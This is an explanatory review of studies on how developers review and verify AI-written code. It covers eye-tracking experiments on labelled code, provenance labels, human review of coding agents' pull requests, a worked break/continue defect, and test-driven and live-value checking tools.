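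Experience seems to change how people judge their own skill. In *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025) asked 105 developers to rate their skill at writing secure code with and without AI. Ratings for work without AI rose steeply with experience, while ratings for work with AI had almost no relation to it. Among developers with more than ten years' experience, 70% considered themselves advanced without AI and only 10% with it. No students or other learners considered themselves advanced without AI, but 23% did with it.

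Kudriavtseva and colleagues suggest that the less experienced developers may be overestimating themselves because they know less about the flaws in AI-written code. But some of them may be right that AI helps. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, developers with no security experience averaged 1.80 out of 5 without AI and 2.68 with the paid version of Gemini. Those with security experience gained much less, going from 1.81 to 2.00. So a novice can be right that AI has improved their code and still be far too confident that it is secure, because code that scores 2.68 still has several common flaws.

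## What does eye tracking show about attention to AI code?

A programmer who misses a defect may never have looked at the faulty line, or may have looked at it and seen nothing wrong. An eye tracker can help tell these cases apart. It usually sits below the screen and records where on the screen the person is looking, often 60 times a second.

People take in most visual information during fixations, the pauses of roughly 200 milliseconds or more between rapid eye movements called saccades. Researchers mark out *areas of interest* on the screen, such as one function or a file of tests, and add up the fixation times in each area to measure how long someone looked at it.

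These measurements show much more about where people look than about what they think. Long fixations often mean that someone is processing difficult material, but they don't show whether the difficulty comes from a bug, a confusing layout or inexperience. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) predicts longer fixations when people code without AI, because they have to construct the solution themselves. Surface flaws also attract the eye. In a Java review task in *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort, Trustworthiness Perceptions*, incorrect capitalization was among the errors that drew the most attention.

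Saccade length is even harder to interpret. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) treat short saccades as a sign of thorough reading. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (*Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, 2020) expected them to indicate low trust and inefficient searching. Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis (*GazeCopilot*, 2025) associate them with novices, who read line by line while experts jump between the important blocks. Each interpretation could be right in some situations, but length alone doesn't show which one applies. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues on silent defects, gaze also didn't reliably indicate success.

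### Longer looks at labelled code

Khojah and colleagues recruited 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations, with an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests. The researchers told them to imagine a company that let its developers use a chatbot called CodeForgeAI as long as they labelled the code it wrote. Two of the four files contained one or two labelled segments.

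CodeForgeAI did not exist, and people had written all the code. The researchers took it from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, then added faults and stylistic problems. Some participants saw a given segment with the label and others saw it without, so any consistent difference in attention had to come from the label rather than the quality of the code.

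Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The increase was largest on a 25-line segment, where the label added about 15 seconds (60%). On a six-line segment with nested conditions, it added about five seconds (33%), and on very short segments it made no meaningful difference. The estimates for individual segments are imprecise because people read at very different speeds.

The length of reviewers' saccades hardly changed with the label. For most segments, the average was between 85 and 110 pixels with or without it, and differed by only two or three pixels. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

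That conclusion relies too heavily on saccade length, which can stay the same even when a review is more thorough. If a reviewer reads a function twice instead of once, total fixation time doubles but average saccade length doesn't change. On the second reading, the reviewer may check what happens when two values are equal.

The extra time is not evidence of better checking either, because the researchers did not score which faults people found and told participants that their performance would not be assessed. One segment, a short function that converts Celsius to kelvins, shows how little looking time reveals. It adds 273.15 unless a setting called `interval` indicates that the number is a difference between two temperatures, in which case it returns the number unchanged.

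The function's description wrongly mentions Fahrenheit, and its last line tests `interval` again even though the function has already returned if `interval` is true. But the calculation is correct, because a difference of ten degrees Celsius is also a difference of ten kelvins. One reviewer might spend 20 seconds puzzling over the redundant test and another might spend 20 seconds checking the arithmetic, and their total fixation times would be the same.

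### What reviewers did with the label

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code, but they tended to glance at the labelled segments or the prompt for obvious problems.

The other 12 changed what they looked for, depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic, and one developer expected AI code to pass the tests and "still be logically wrong". Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on readability and coding conventions. The label shifted this second group's attention from what the code computes to its style, which is only a plausibility cue.

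The label also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement, looking back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched. Seven treated it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code was for, and two did both. Comparing the code with the prompt can expose an omission. Reading the prompt as documentation may be riskier, because the reader then starts out believing that the code does what the prompt says.

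The label combined a claim about the code's origin with highlighting and a prompt, so the experiment cannot show which of these held people's attention. Reviewers may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, and they could just as well compare a colleague's code with a written requirement.

### An earlier experiment that counted repairs

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, measured whether people fixed defects. They asked 28 participants, mostly students, to check and repair code from an early version of Copilot in three Java projects. They told half that Copilot had written the code. Of the other 14, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised.

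The code had 12 known bugs. In one, the code for creating a lion gave it feathers. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the other group 44.6%, a difference of about one and a half bugs per person. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.042).

| Average per task | Told | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixation time (seconds) | 254.3 | 206.7 | 0.050 |
| Time reading the instructions (seconds) | 48.6 | 67.4 | 0.029 |
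| Total saccade time (seconds) | 2.30 | 1.71 | 0.076 |
| Uses of code-tracing features | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |

Code-tracing features let a programmer search for a name or jump to a function's definition. Tang and colleagues interpret the greater use of these features and the longer saccade time as signs of more effort spent searching. The informed group also reported working harder. But the evidence for extra searching is only suggestive, because the researchers compared around 20 measures of behaviour, workload and gaze, and about two would pass a 10% significance threshold by chance even if the information had no effect.

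Participants often shifted their gaze between the code and its comments, which mostly contained the prompts for Copilot. Tang and colleagues say that informed participants paid more attention to these prompts, but they label the reported ratio as time on code divided by time on comments, so a higher value would mean less attention to the prompts. The label is probably reversed, because otherwise both groups would have spent more than four times as long on the comments as on the code.

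The informed group's better repair rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a label would make an unsuspecting reviewer suspicious, because everyone in the experiment knew they had to find and fix errors. The informed group may also have done better partly because they asked Copilot for more help. In addition, an error such as a lion with feathers is easier to spot than many of the errors that remain after a current agent has tested its own work.

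### Looking at the tests instead of the code

Bertram and colleagues studied automatic repair tools in 2020, before AI coding assistants were common. Ten students reviewed six bug fixes for a Java charting program. The researchers randomly attributed three fixes to a person and three to jGenProg, a repair program, regardless of their true source.

Reviewers spent about the same time on both groups of fixes, averaging 350 seconds for those attributed to a person and 348 for those attributed to jGenProg. But they looked more at the relevant code when they thought a person had written the fix, and more at the tests when they thought a machine had. Neither their accuracy (60% for fixes attributed to a person and 65% for those attributed to jGenProg) nor the share of fixes they accepted differed significantly. With only ten students, the experiment could have missed a substantial difference in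 either.

Looking at the tests is more useful if the reviewer asks which cases they leave out than if the reviewer only confirms that they cover the reported bug. Bertram and colleagues point out that automatic repair tools often produce fixes that pass the available tests without correcting the underlying problem. A modern agent that reruns the tests until they pass could leave the same kind of error, and a reviewer who moves from the code to the tests would then be relying on evidence the agent has already used.

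Labels unrelated to AI can also redirect attention. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) told 37 students that a fix came from either a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a less experienced one paid $40. The label changed how the students distributed their attention but not how well they performed, and they did not report being influenced by the developer's experience. A change in gaze after an AI label may therefore not reflect beliefs about AI in particular.

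### Novices who looked but were misled

In *The Widening Gap* (2024), Prather, Reeves and colleagues used eye tracking to follow individual students instead of comparing averages. They watched 21 students in a first programming course write a short C++ program with Copilot and ChatGPT. The program had to read numbers until the user entered zero, then report whether more of them were positive or negative. The researchers replayed each session with the student's gaze drawn over the screen.

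Copilot misled one student by suggesting five separate variables for the input. The example in the task had four numbers, so the student deleted one variable and wrote a program that accepted exactly four. The program passed 1 of 25 tests. When the student later asked ChatGPT for help, they looked straight at its code and skipped the explanation.

Another student looked repeatedly from ChatGPT's solution to their own program, but put pieces of the solution in the wrong places. Their gaze alone might have suggested careful comparison. By contrast, a student who finished without difficulty only glanced at some suggestions before rejecting them. A glance was enough because this student already had a clear plan.

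Students who struggled accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 24.5% for the others. The two groups overlapped considerably. Three of the students who finished without difficulty accepted about 30%, and those suggestions were exactly what they needed. All but one of the 21 students eventually produced a working program, though Prather and colleagues believe that most of those who struggled thought they understood more than they did. Every student had access to AI, so the study cannot show how many would have struggled without it.

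### Belief, origin and skill

The four studies differ in what they varied, which limits how far their results can support one another.

| Study | What differed between the cases compared | Who wrote the code | Evidence on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khojah and colleagues | Label, highlighting and prompt | People | None scored |
| Tang and colleagues | Whether participants knew the origin | Copilot | Informed group repaired more bugs |
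| Bertram and colleagues | Supposed author | People (4 fixes), repair tool (2) | No significant difference |
| Prather and colleagues | Whether students struggled | Students with AI | 20 of 21 finished |

The first three studies show that people may look differently at code when they believe a machine wrote it. Prather and colleagues' observations are about skill, but they did not vary skill experimentally, and the students who struggled also tended to have lower grades.

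None of the four studies compared AI-written and human-written code while keeping readers' beliefs about who wrote it the same. They therefore cannot show whether people read AI code differently because of how it is written. To find out, researchers would have to match code from both sources for task, length and type of defect, and hide its origin.

### Are provenance labels worth using?

A *provenance label* shows where code came from, such as an AI tool. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak recommends showing these labels where people review code, so that reviewers don't waste attention guessing the source. Jarmak calls Tang and colleagues' experiment strong evidence for such labels, but "promising" would be more accurate, because this is a single experiment with 28 participants and a result close to the significance threshold.

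A much larger experiment found that disclosing AI use made no detectable difference to reviewers' ratings of the code or its author, or to the number of comments they left. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. A short message with each piece said whether the author had used AI. The author's job title did affect the ratings, with engineers judging the same code lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they believed a junior colleague had written it.

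Butler and colleagues attribute the AI disclosure's lack of effect on ratings to the engineers' familiarity with AI, since 97.8% of them used it to generate code themselves. Some engineers may also have overlooked the disclosure, as only 28 of 238 pieces of written feedback on code with it mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. The results do not contradict those of Khojah and colleagues, who used a far more conspicuous label and measured looking time instead of ratings. Neither team reports whether labels helped people find more of the planted faults.

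Labels can also bias reviewers against the author. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The difference came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) likewise found that reviewers judged code of equal quality differently depending on who appeared to have written it. Authors who expect to be judged for using AI have a reason to leave the label off.

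It is also often unclear what a label should cover. Jarmak notes that one pull request may contain a person's outline, generated code, generated tests and later repairs by hand. A label on part of it could draw attention away from faults elsewhere. In one of Khojah and colleagues' files, the lines just above a labelled segment store `None` when there are no existing headers, then try to update it as if it were a set of headers, which can crash the program. A reviewer who focused on the labelled lines could miss this.

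AI labels also direct attention less well as AI writes more of the code. At Google, where AI generates 75% of new code, an AI label would mark most of what reviewers see. Labels that flag risk would be more selective, for example by marking changes that affect payments or unusual cases that nobody has tested.

Teams still have good reasons to keep provenance information available. Labels take little effort to add, and a record of the prompt can help a reviewer compare the code with what its author wanted. But the evidence is too weak for a team to treat a label as a safeguard against defects or to relax another check because of it.

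Jarmak suggests comparing reviews with and without disclosure under a team's actual working conditions. The comparison should use known defects and count how many of them reviewers find, including those in unlabelled code. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one Tang and colleagues found between their groups, a team would need about 225 independent reviews of a defect with the label and another 225 without it.

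### Could gaze trigger a warning?

An editor connected to an eye tracker could, in principle, detect that a programmer was reading carelessly and interrupt before they accepted the code. *GazePrinter* (2026) mentions an earlier prototype, iReview, that predicts the quality of a code review from gaze and heart-rate variability. But even a fairly good prediction could produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a reviewer is about to accept 100 changes and has missed a defect in five of them. If a warning appears for 70% of the defective changes and 30% of the sound ones, the reviewer will see about 32 warnings, only three or four of them correct, and would soon learn to dismiss them.

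Elfares and colleagues tested whether live gaze data could help make code easier to understand. Their system measured how 25 developers read deliberately messy code, inferred what they found difficult and prompted Copilot to improve those aspects of the code. The developers answered two questions about the code before and after the changes. Their scores rose by an average of 1.44 points out of 2 with live gaze data, 1.32 with a fixed prompt that addressed every kind of difficulty, and 0.56 when they wrote their own prompts. The advantage of live data over the fixed prompt was statistically significant but small, so most of the improvement did not depend on eye tracking.

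The experiment measured comprehension, not whether people caught defects. Clearer code may make a wrong comparison easier to see, but it may also be more convincing. The system's difficulty thresholds were averages from novices reading well-structured code, so many novices would exceed some of them even when nothing was wrong.

A more modest warning could list the changed lines that the reviewer had not looked at. This requires no guess about what the reviewer was thinking, and someone who has never looked at a line has almost certainly not checked it by reading. But it would not help with missing code, such as the missing refunds in the billing task, because a reviewer who had looked at every line of that function would get no warning.

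## What happens to AI code in team review?

In many teams, a second person has to approve code before it becomes part of the product. The programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes, and colleagues read it, comment on it and decide whether to merge it into the main code. Unlike the distracted second person in Skitka's experiment, a code reviewer is there to look for problems, so review ought to catch some of the defects the programmer missed.

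### Code review before AI

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how review became much lighter in the decades before AI. In 1976, Fagan introduced formal inspections, in which people with assigned roles studied the code, met to go through it, and checked the repairs. Fagan reported that inspections could find most errors before testing, in some cases up to 80%. The true share was probably lower, because such a figure can only count errors that somebody eventually found.

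Votta later found that people discovered most defects while preparing alone, not in the meeting. Teams gradually replaced meetings with written comments, and by the 2010s most reviews took between a few hours and a day. Votta's result was a good reason to drop the meeting, but not to skip the careful preparation. Yet modern reviews tend to involve few people, brief discussion and rapid approval, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026).

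Research on modern code review also found that most of the changes made in response to review were for maintainability, such as clearer names or simpler structure, and a minority concerned what the code did. A reviewer could leave several useful comments on the billing function from the earlier experiment without noticing that it ignores refunds.

Kamalı and colleagues list reviewers' workload and the complexity of a change among the factors that affect review quality. Agents that produce more code, in larger changes, would therefore strain review even if their code were no worse than people's.

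### Acceptance and speed

AIDev is the largest public dataset of agents' pull requests. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected 456,535 pull requests that five agents had opened on GitHub, a code-sharing site, by June 2025. They compared 7,122 of these, all from popular projects, with about 6,600 that people had submitted to the same projects.

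| Author | Accepted | Median time to acceptance | Median time to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 3.9 hours | 27.6 hours |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 hours | 93.9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 hours | 4.6 hours |

Projects accepted every agent's pull requests less often than people's. Part of the gap is due to pull requests that apparently had not been decided yet. Leaving those out raises the acceptance rate to 54% for Copilot and 83% for people. These are early agents, so their acceptance rates are a poor guide to current agents' rates.

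A rejection does not always mean the code was wrong. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* Only 35.7% showed clear evidence that the agent had failed, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

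### Who comments, and on what

Duma and colleagues used a later release of AIDev to compare agents' pull requests with people's in the same projects. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| With at least one human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |
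| Share of human comments that give an agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Other human comments per 100 pull requests, excluding commands to automated tools | 43 | 74 |

People visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests, whether a person or an agent wrote them, but they left far fewer ordinary comments on the agents' work. Many of their comments instead gave an agent instructions, such as telling it to fix a failed style check.

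This does not necessarily mean that people evaluated agents' code less. A reviewer who tells Copilot to subtract refunds has found a defect, but Duma and colleagues would count that comment as steering an agent. Their category of ordinary human comments includes "LGTM" ("looks good to me") and "thanks", because they could not reliably separate such remarks from technical criticism. The comparison therefore shows that people communicate differently when an agent wrote the code, but not how much substantive criticism each kind of code received.

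The choice of projects also makes a large difference. In the wider set of 33,596 agent pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review and only 15.9% had any visible human participation. Almost two-thirds of that set came from Codex, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). In the popular projects that Li and colleagues studied, 75.3% of people's pull requests had no explicit review, compared with 58.2% of agents', so one can't conclude from the 61.4% alone that AI code is especially likely to escape review.

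A reviewer may have read a pull request carefully and left no comments because they found nothing to criticise. Some of the "human" pull requests probably contained AI-written code, since the researchers could remove only those with some visible sign of it.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that Haider and Zimmermann analysed 19,450 comments on specific lines of agents' pull requests. Besides correctness, reviewers often raised documentation, code structure, style, testing and security, a mix similar to that in reviews before AI. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers looked more closely or that the code needed more correction.

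### Merged without visible correction

Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged agent pull requests, chosen from a set that excluded those with only automated reviews. In 79.1%, they saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or made one. Reviewers' feedback led the agent to revise its code in 7.7%, and reviewers changed the code themselves in another 7.7%. The remaining 5.5% were unclear. When reviewers intervened, they dealt more often with missing tests, the set-up of automated checks or the project's conventions than with the code's main function.

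The 79.1% is the closest available figure for the share merged without substantive human comment, but it may include pull requests where a reviewer raised a serious question and accepted the answer without asking for a change. The researchers did not read human-written pull requests in the same way, so the figure has no baseline.

How much reviewers shape the code also depends heavily on the agent. Reviewers visibly shaped 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests (59%) but only one of Codex's 167. How people use the two tools may explain some of this difference. A project maintainer assigns a reported problem to Copilot, which writes the code and opens the pull request itself, so any human checking has to happen afterwards, where researchers can see it. If Codex users checked and corrected the code before opening a pull request, that work would not appear in the review.

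### What a quick approval means

Half of Codex's accepted pull requests closed within about 18 minutes. That could mean the changes were easy, someone had already checked them, or the review was superficial.

More of Codex's work was easy. Documentation made up 21.3% of its pull requests, compared with 7.8% of people's, and projects accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes. Documentation should therefore account for about 29% of Codex's accepted pull requests. Even if all of those closed within 18 minutes, at least 21 of every 100 accepted Codex pull requests were for other work and closed within the same time. Some of those were probably easy too, since agents' changes altered the code's structure less often than people's did.

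Earlier checking could explain much of the remaining speed, because the 18 minutes start when the pull request opens and would not include an hour of testing beforehand. The time also includes waiting. A colleague might leave a pull request for three and a half hours and then read it for ten minutes. A developer who merges their own agent's work does not have to wait for anyone, so approval is quick but the code gets no independent review.

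Reviewers would like authors to do this earlier checking. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience and found that AI authorship alone did not make them reject a change. They were more willing to review an AI-written change if it was limited in scope, came with evidence beyond the automated checks, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to work out things the author should already know.

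Li and colleagues warn that the speed may reflect superficial review, but they cannot tell how often it does. Their breakdown by type of task helps identify easy changes. Duma and colleagues compare pull requests within the same projects, which removes some differences between projects, but they do not adjust for the size or complexity of each change. Peralta and colleagues can see when reviewers correct code, but not when they read it without leaving a comment. To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to compare changes of similar type and size, record what the author had already tested, and count the defects that appeared after merging.

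### Slower reviews inside companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed hundreds of firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools, and compared them with firms that adopted later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments. These results contradict the idea that AI has generally led reviewers to approve code without scrutiny.

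Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives figures from the November version of the study, which covers 655 firms. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Once started, reviews took 58.5% longer. Larger changes explain little of this, because the average pull request grew by only about 6% (lines of code rose by 44% and the number of pull requests by 35.7%). Waiting for authors to make corrections may account for some of the extra time, but it would not explain the additional comments.

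Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written that most teams approve code with little scrutiny, but withdrew that claim and now sees review as a working safeguard under heavy load. The review data reasonably support this view, but the bug reports support it less strongly. Silent defects may take months to surface, and the study has no data on outages. Firms that pay for software to analyse their engineering work may also be more disciplined than most.

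The open-source and company records may differ partly because of who or what reviews the code. At the companies, people still did most of the reviewing, and reviewers already knew the code in 82.8% of cases. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research by He and colleagues which found that automated review has overtaken human review in open-source projects that have adopted agents.

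The average can also hide changes that nobody reviews. *Agentic Code Review* quotes figures from Faros, which sells software to engineering teams, in which pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3% while the median review took more than five times as long. Teams could be reading some changes more carefully and merging others unread. But if the 31.3% is a rise in the number of unreviewed pull requests rather than their share, it may largely reflect a rise in pull requests overall.

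### What reviewers find difficult

Longer reviews do not necessarily satisfy reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. About a third (35%) said that at least half the time, their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. Asked how this had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47% said it happened more often and 19% said less often.

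| Problem in review | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

The last row is an improvement. Full descriptions have become more common, and AI tools that write them may be responsible. A full description used to suggest that the author understood the change, but it is now weaker evidence of that because the author may be unable to answer a question about the change.

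Reviewers can also rely less on what they know about a change's author. One developer told Newman and colleagues that colleagues who usually wrote working code used to get a less rigorous review, but every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's would get. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) says that a reviewer usually knows which parts of a program a colleague understands and can ask about anything odd, whereas a model's code looks equally sound throughout.

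Of the developers surveyed, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. This is sensible if tests and other tools catch the detailed errors. If they don't, a reviewer may approve well-designed code that contains a wrong comparison.

All these answers are developers' impressions, and people may remember frustrating reviews more easily than routine ones. The answers cannot show how many more defects reviewers let through.

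### Approval without full understanding

LeadDev, which publishes material for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported the results in November 2026:

- 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote.
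- 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.
- 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the 47% does not mean that people have stopped reviewing at those organisations. But manual review can leave gaps in understanding: 58% said they understand a change's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

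The 26% sounds alarming partly because it includes only the most confident respondents, not those who were fairly confident. Even a good reviewer may not understand every detail of a colleague's change. CodeRabbit benefits if companies believe that human reviewers are overwhelmed, although Chen and Stratton found a review bottleneck in much larger records from another company.

Using the same agent to write and review code is a more specific concern because of the correlated errors Melo warned about. Li and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the AIDev records, where Copilot's own review tool produced 91.0% of the automated reviews of Copilot's pull requests. Human supervision only partly addresses this problem. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This can expose false alarms but not the defects the AI reviewer doesn't flag.

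Few of these organisations could find out how well their reviews work, because only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production. More respondents (30%) said their organisations track how much AI processing they use. If an organisation measures review time but not the defects that reach production, a careless approval would look like an improvement because it takes less time.

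### One changed word in moved code

Some defects become visible only after review. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but would have disrupted how people view their mail about 99% of the time. The team realised this only after adding the change to the main code.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier describes another case in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025). A language model that was reorganising a program changed a `break` to a `continue` while moving code from one file to another. The program should have logged an error once, but it entered an infinite loop and crashed the system. In a comment on the post, a reader was surprised that the team had relied on manual review to check the move.

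An invented function shows how such a change works. It collects messages until there are none left or the connection fails:

```python
def read_messages(source):
    messages = []
    while True:
        try:
            message = source.receive()
        except ConnectionError:
            log_error("connection lost")
            break        # after the move: continue
        if message is None:
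            break
        messages.append(message)
    return messages
```

In Python, `break` leaves a loop and `continue` starts its next round. With `break`, the function logs the lost connection and returns the messages it already has. With `continue`, it retries immediately, and if the connection stays down, it logs the same error forever. The faulty `continue` version looks reasonable because programs often retry after a connection fails. It also behaves correctly whenever the connection works, so an ordinary test would pass.

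A reviewer could easily miss the difference. Review tools typically show moved code as a block of deleted lines in one file and a block of added lines in another. They mark every line in both blocks as changed, so the one word that changed does not stand out. The reviewer has to compare the blocks line by line or trust that the agent copied the code exactly.

A test with a permanently broken connection would expose the defect:

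```python
class BrokenConnection:
    def receive(self):
        raise ConnectionError

def test_stops_when_connection_is_lost():
    assert read_messages(BrokenConnection()) == []
```

The original function passes because it returns an empty list. The altered one loops forever, so the test needs a time limit in order to fail. A simpler check for moved code doesn't require anyone to suspect lost connections. A program can compare the deleted block with the added one and show the reviewer only the lines that differ, in this case the one with `continue`.

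## Do tests, live values and explanations improve checking?

Programmers can miss a defect like the misplaced `continue` because they never think of a test that would expose it. To help them, researchers have built tools that propose test cases, display variables' values as the code runs, or explain the code in words.

### Questions about test cases

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a tool in which the programmer answers questions about test cases before seeing any code. The paper's main example is a function that should accept only strings made of two runs of lowercase letters joined by one underscore, such as `aa_bb`.

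Suppose a model writes three versions. Version C is correct. Version B also accepts strings with more than two runs, and version A accepts those as well as strings that begin with a capital letter. The model also proposes tests, some of which are wrong.

| Proposed test | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Aa_bb` gives True | passes | fails | fails | 1/2 |
| `aa_bb_cc` gives True | passes | passes | fails | 1/2 |
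| `aa_bb` gives True | passes | passes | passes | 0 |

TiCoder runs every test on every version, which divides the versions into those that pass and those that fail. It then scores the test:

score = (size of the smaller group) / (size of the larger group).

A test scores 1 if it splits the versions evenly, because TiCoder can then discard half of them whichever way the programmer answers. It scores 0 if every version passes, because it doesn't help the programmer choose between them.

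Here TiCoder might ask whether `aa_bb_cc` should give True. If the programmer says no, TiCoder discards A and B, leaving only C. Without that answer, it would put A first and C last, because it ranks versions by how many of the proposed tests they pass, and two of the three tests are wrong.

Fifteen programmers from industry and academia each did three short tasks, using a different form of the tool for each. One form listed five versions of the code. Another asked participants to approve or reject two tests, then showed the remaining versions. The last form worked the same way, except that participants had to supply each test's expected output themselves. Each list of five contained one correct version. Participants could run the code, and had to pick out the correct version or decide that there was none.

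| Average result | No tests | Approve or reject tests | Supply expected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load (out of 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (out of 20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Approving or rejecting tests significantly improved correctness, while supplying outputs gave a smaller gain that was not significant. Both significantly reduced mental load. Neither significantly changed confidence or total time, which included answering the questions.

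Part of the improvement came from having fewer versions to choose from. Participants who answered the questions correctly saw three or four versions instead of five, which raises the success rate of a guess from 20% to between 25% and 33%. That is far too little to explain the rise from 0.40 to 0.84. A more serious limitation is that the choices always included a correct version, so the experiment doesn't show whether TiCoder would help someone reject a single wrong answer from an agent.

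Supplying an expected output was error-prone. In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 approved it, but half of the participants who had to work out the answer themselves said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that some people might also have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it. TiCoder discards every version of the code that contradicts the programmer's answer, so a wrong answer removes the correct version.

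The researchers also simulated a user who never makes mistakes. On 427 short Python problems, GPT-4's first choice was correct 67% of the time before the user judged any tests, 82% after the user approved or rejected one test, and 84% after five. The improvement is an upper limit for those problems, and most of it came from the first test.

TiCoder's scoring also misses mistakes that all the versions share, because it looks for inputs on which they disagree. If every version of the billing function ignored refunds, a test with a charge and an equal refund would score 0, so the scoring would not lead TiCoder to ask about it.

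### Values beside the code

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes LEAP, an editor that runs AI-written Python as soon as the programmer previews it. LEAP displays variables' values beside each line and updates them with every edit. A programmer could get the same information by adding `print` statements and rerunning the code, but that takes more work.

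One of their tasks was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. This invented version has the same kind of error as some of the AI's suggestions:

```python
def dominant_pair(text):
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
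```

Given `tatagag`, the code returns `ta`, but the correct answer is `ag`. The wrong answer looks reasonable because `ta` occurs twice and no pair occurs more often. An editor like LEAP would also show the contents of `counts`, which are `ta: 2, at: 1, ag: 2, ga: 1`, making the tie between `ta` and `ag` easy to see.

Seventeen people took part, most of them students. Eight had live values, and nine had an ordinary Run button. Each received five AI suggestions per task. None of the suggestions was correct for the letter-pair task, and two were correct for another task, computing statistics from a table of dog data.

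Everyone with live values judged the suggestions accurately in both tasks. In the other group, three people accepted a wrong solution to the letter-pair task, and three ran out of time on the table task before they finished judging the suggestions. Ferdowsi and colleagues count the wrong acceptances as overreliance and the timeouts as under-reliance, though running out of time is not quite the same as distrusting good code.

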